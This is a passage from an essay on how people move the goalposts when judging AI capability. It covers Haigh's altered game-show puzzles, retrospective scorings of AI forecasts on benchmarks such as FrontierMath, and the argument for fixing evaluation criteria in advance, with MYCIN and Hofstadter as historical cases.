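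The study also bears on a recent version of the objection "that's not thinking". Haigh gave ChatGPT six altered versions of a famous game-show puzzle in which a contestant must decide whether to switch doors. Each change removed the advantage of switching, but the program still advised it. He wrote in Communications of the ACM that ChatGPT was "just faking" its reasoning on the original. Kelly and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in newer models, which answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise in 8 percent of their wrong answers. The best models were wrong on only a few percent of tries, so the mistake has become uncommon even on questions chosen to provoke errors. Haigh's altered puzzles were a fair test because a later program could pass them. But if a critic responds to every pass by writing new puzzles, the list of things AI can do will look as empty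 as it does under Rich's definition.

### Forecasts written down in advance

The opposite approach is to write down a prediction and check it later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would reach 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 percent a year early.

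Specialists' forecasts about mathematics were no better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each, in about 2054. Todd counts one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, as solved by AI in September 2026. That November, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof, found with Anthropic's AI, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous conjecture about prime numbers.

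Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Other assessments are less one-sided. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent, though forecasters underestimated progress on a computer security test by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent.

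These results differ partly because the forecasts covered different periods and came from different people. Todd was also unsure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he forecast a midpoint between the two outcomes. All three scorings improve on the older arguments about chess and expert systems because nobody who predicted 32 percent can later claim to have always expected 94, and nobody can drop FrontierMath from the list of hard problems without the change being obvious.

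### Whether criteria set in advance solve the problem

Written forecasts mostly concern tasks whose answers someone can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests. Deciding whether a research question is worth asking, or whether a company should reorganize, takes judgment, and good judges may disagree. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. Todd's evidence fits this in one respect, since most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

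Developers can train a model on millions of attempts when a computer can mark each one, but this is harder when a person has to judge the result. Because the distinction has this practical basis, it would be unfair to call it another moved goalpost, even though it gained attention just as machines were mastering the verifiable tasks. It implies that progress should be fastest on those tasks, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

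The category of open-ended tasks could still shift, as AI does under Rich's definition. If researchers find a reliable way to grade an open-ended task, people may start calling it verifiable, and the set of open-ended tasks that AI does well will always look small. To prevent this, someone has to name the tasks and choose the judges beforehand. Researchers did this when they evaluated MYCIN in 1979, even though choosing drugs for meningitis has no answer key. Their result is still usable almost half a century later, whether or not people now call the program AI.

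Fixed criteria can settle whether a machine did what someone said it could not do. They cannot guarantee that the task was a good measure of intelligence, or stop developers from building machines that excel only at that task. People had overestimated what success at chess would imply, whereas Todd underestimated what success in mathematics would imply. He expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical insights, so he gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. A useful criterion therefore needs to specify both the task and what else a machine that can do it should be able to do. Hofstadter specified both in 1979, which is why Deep Blue could prove him wrong.
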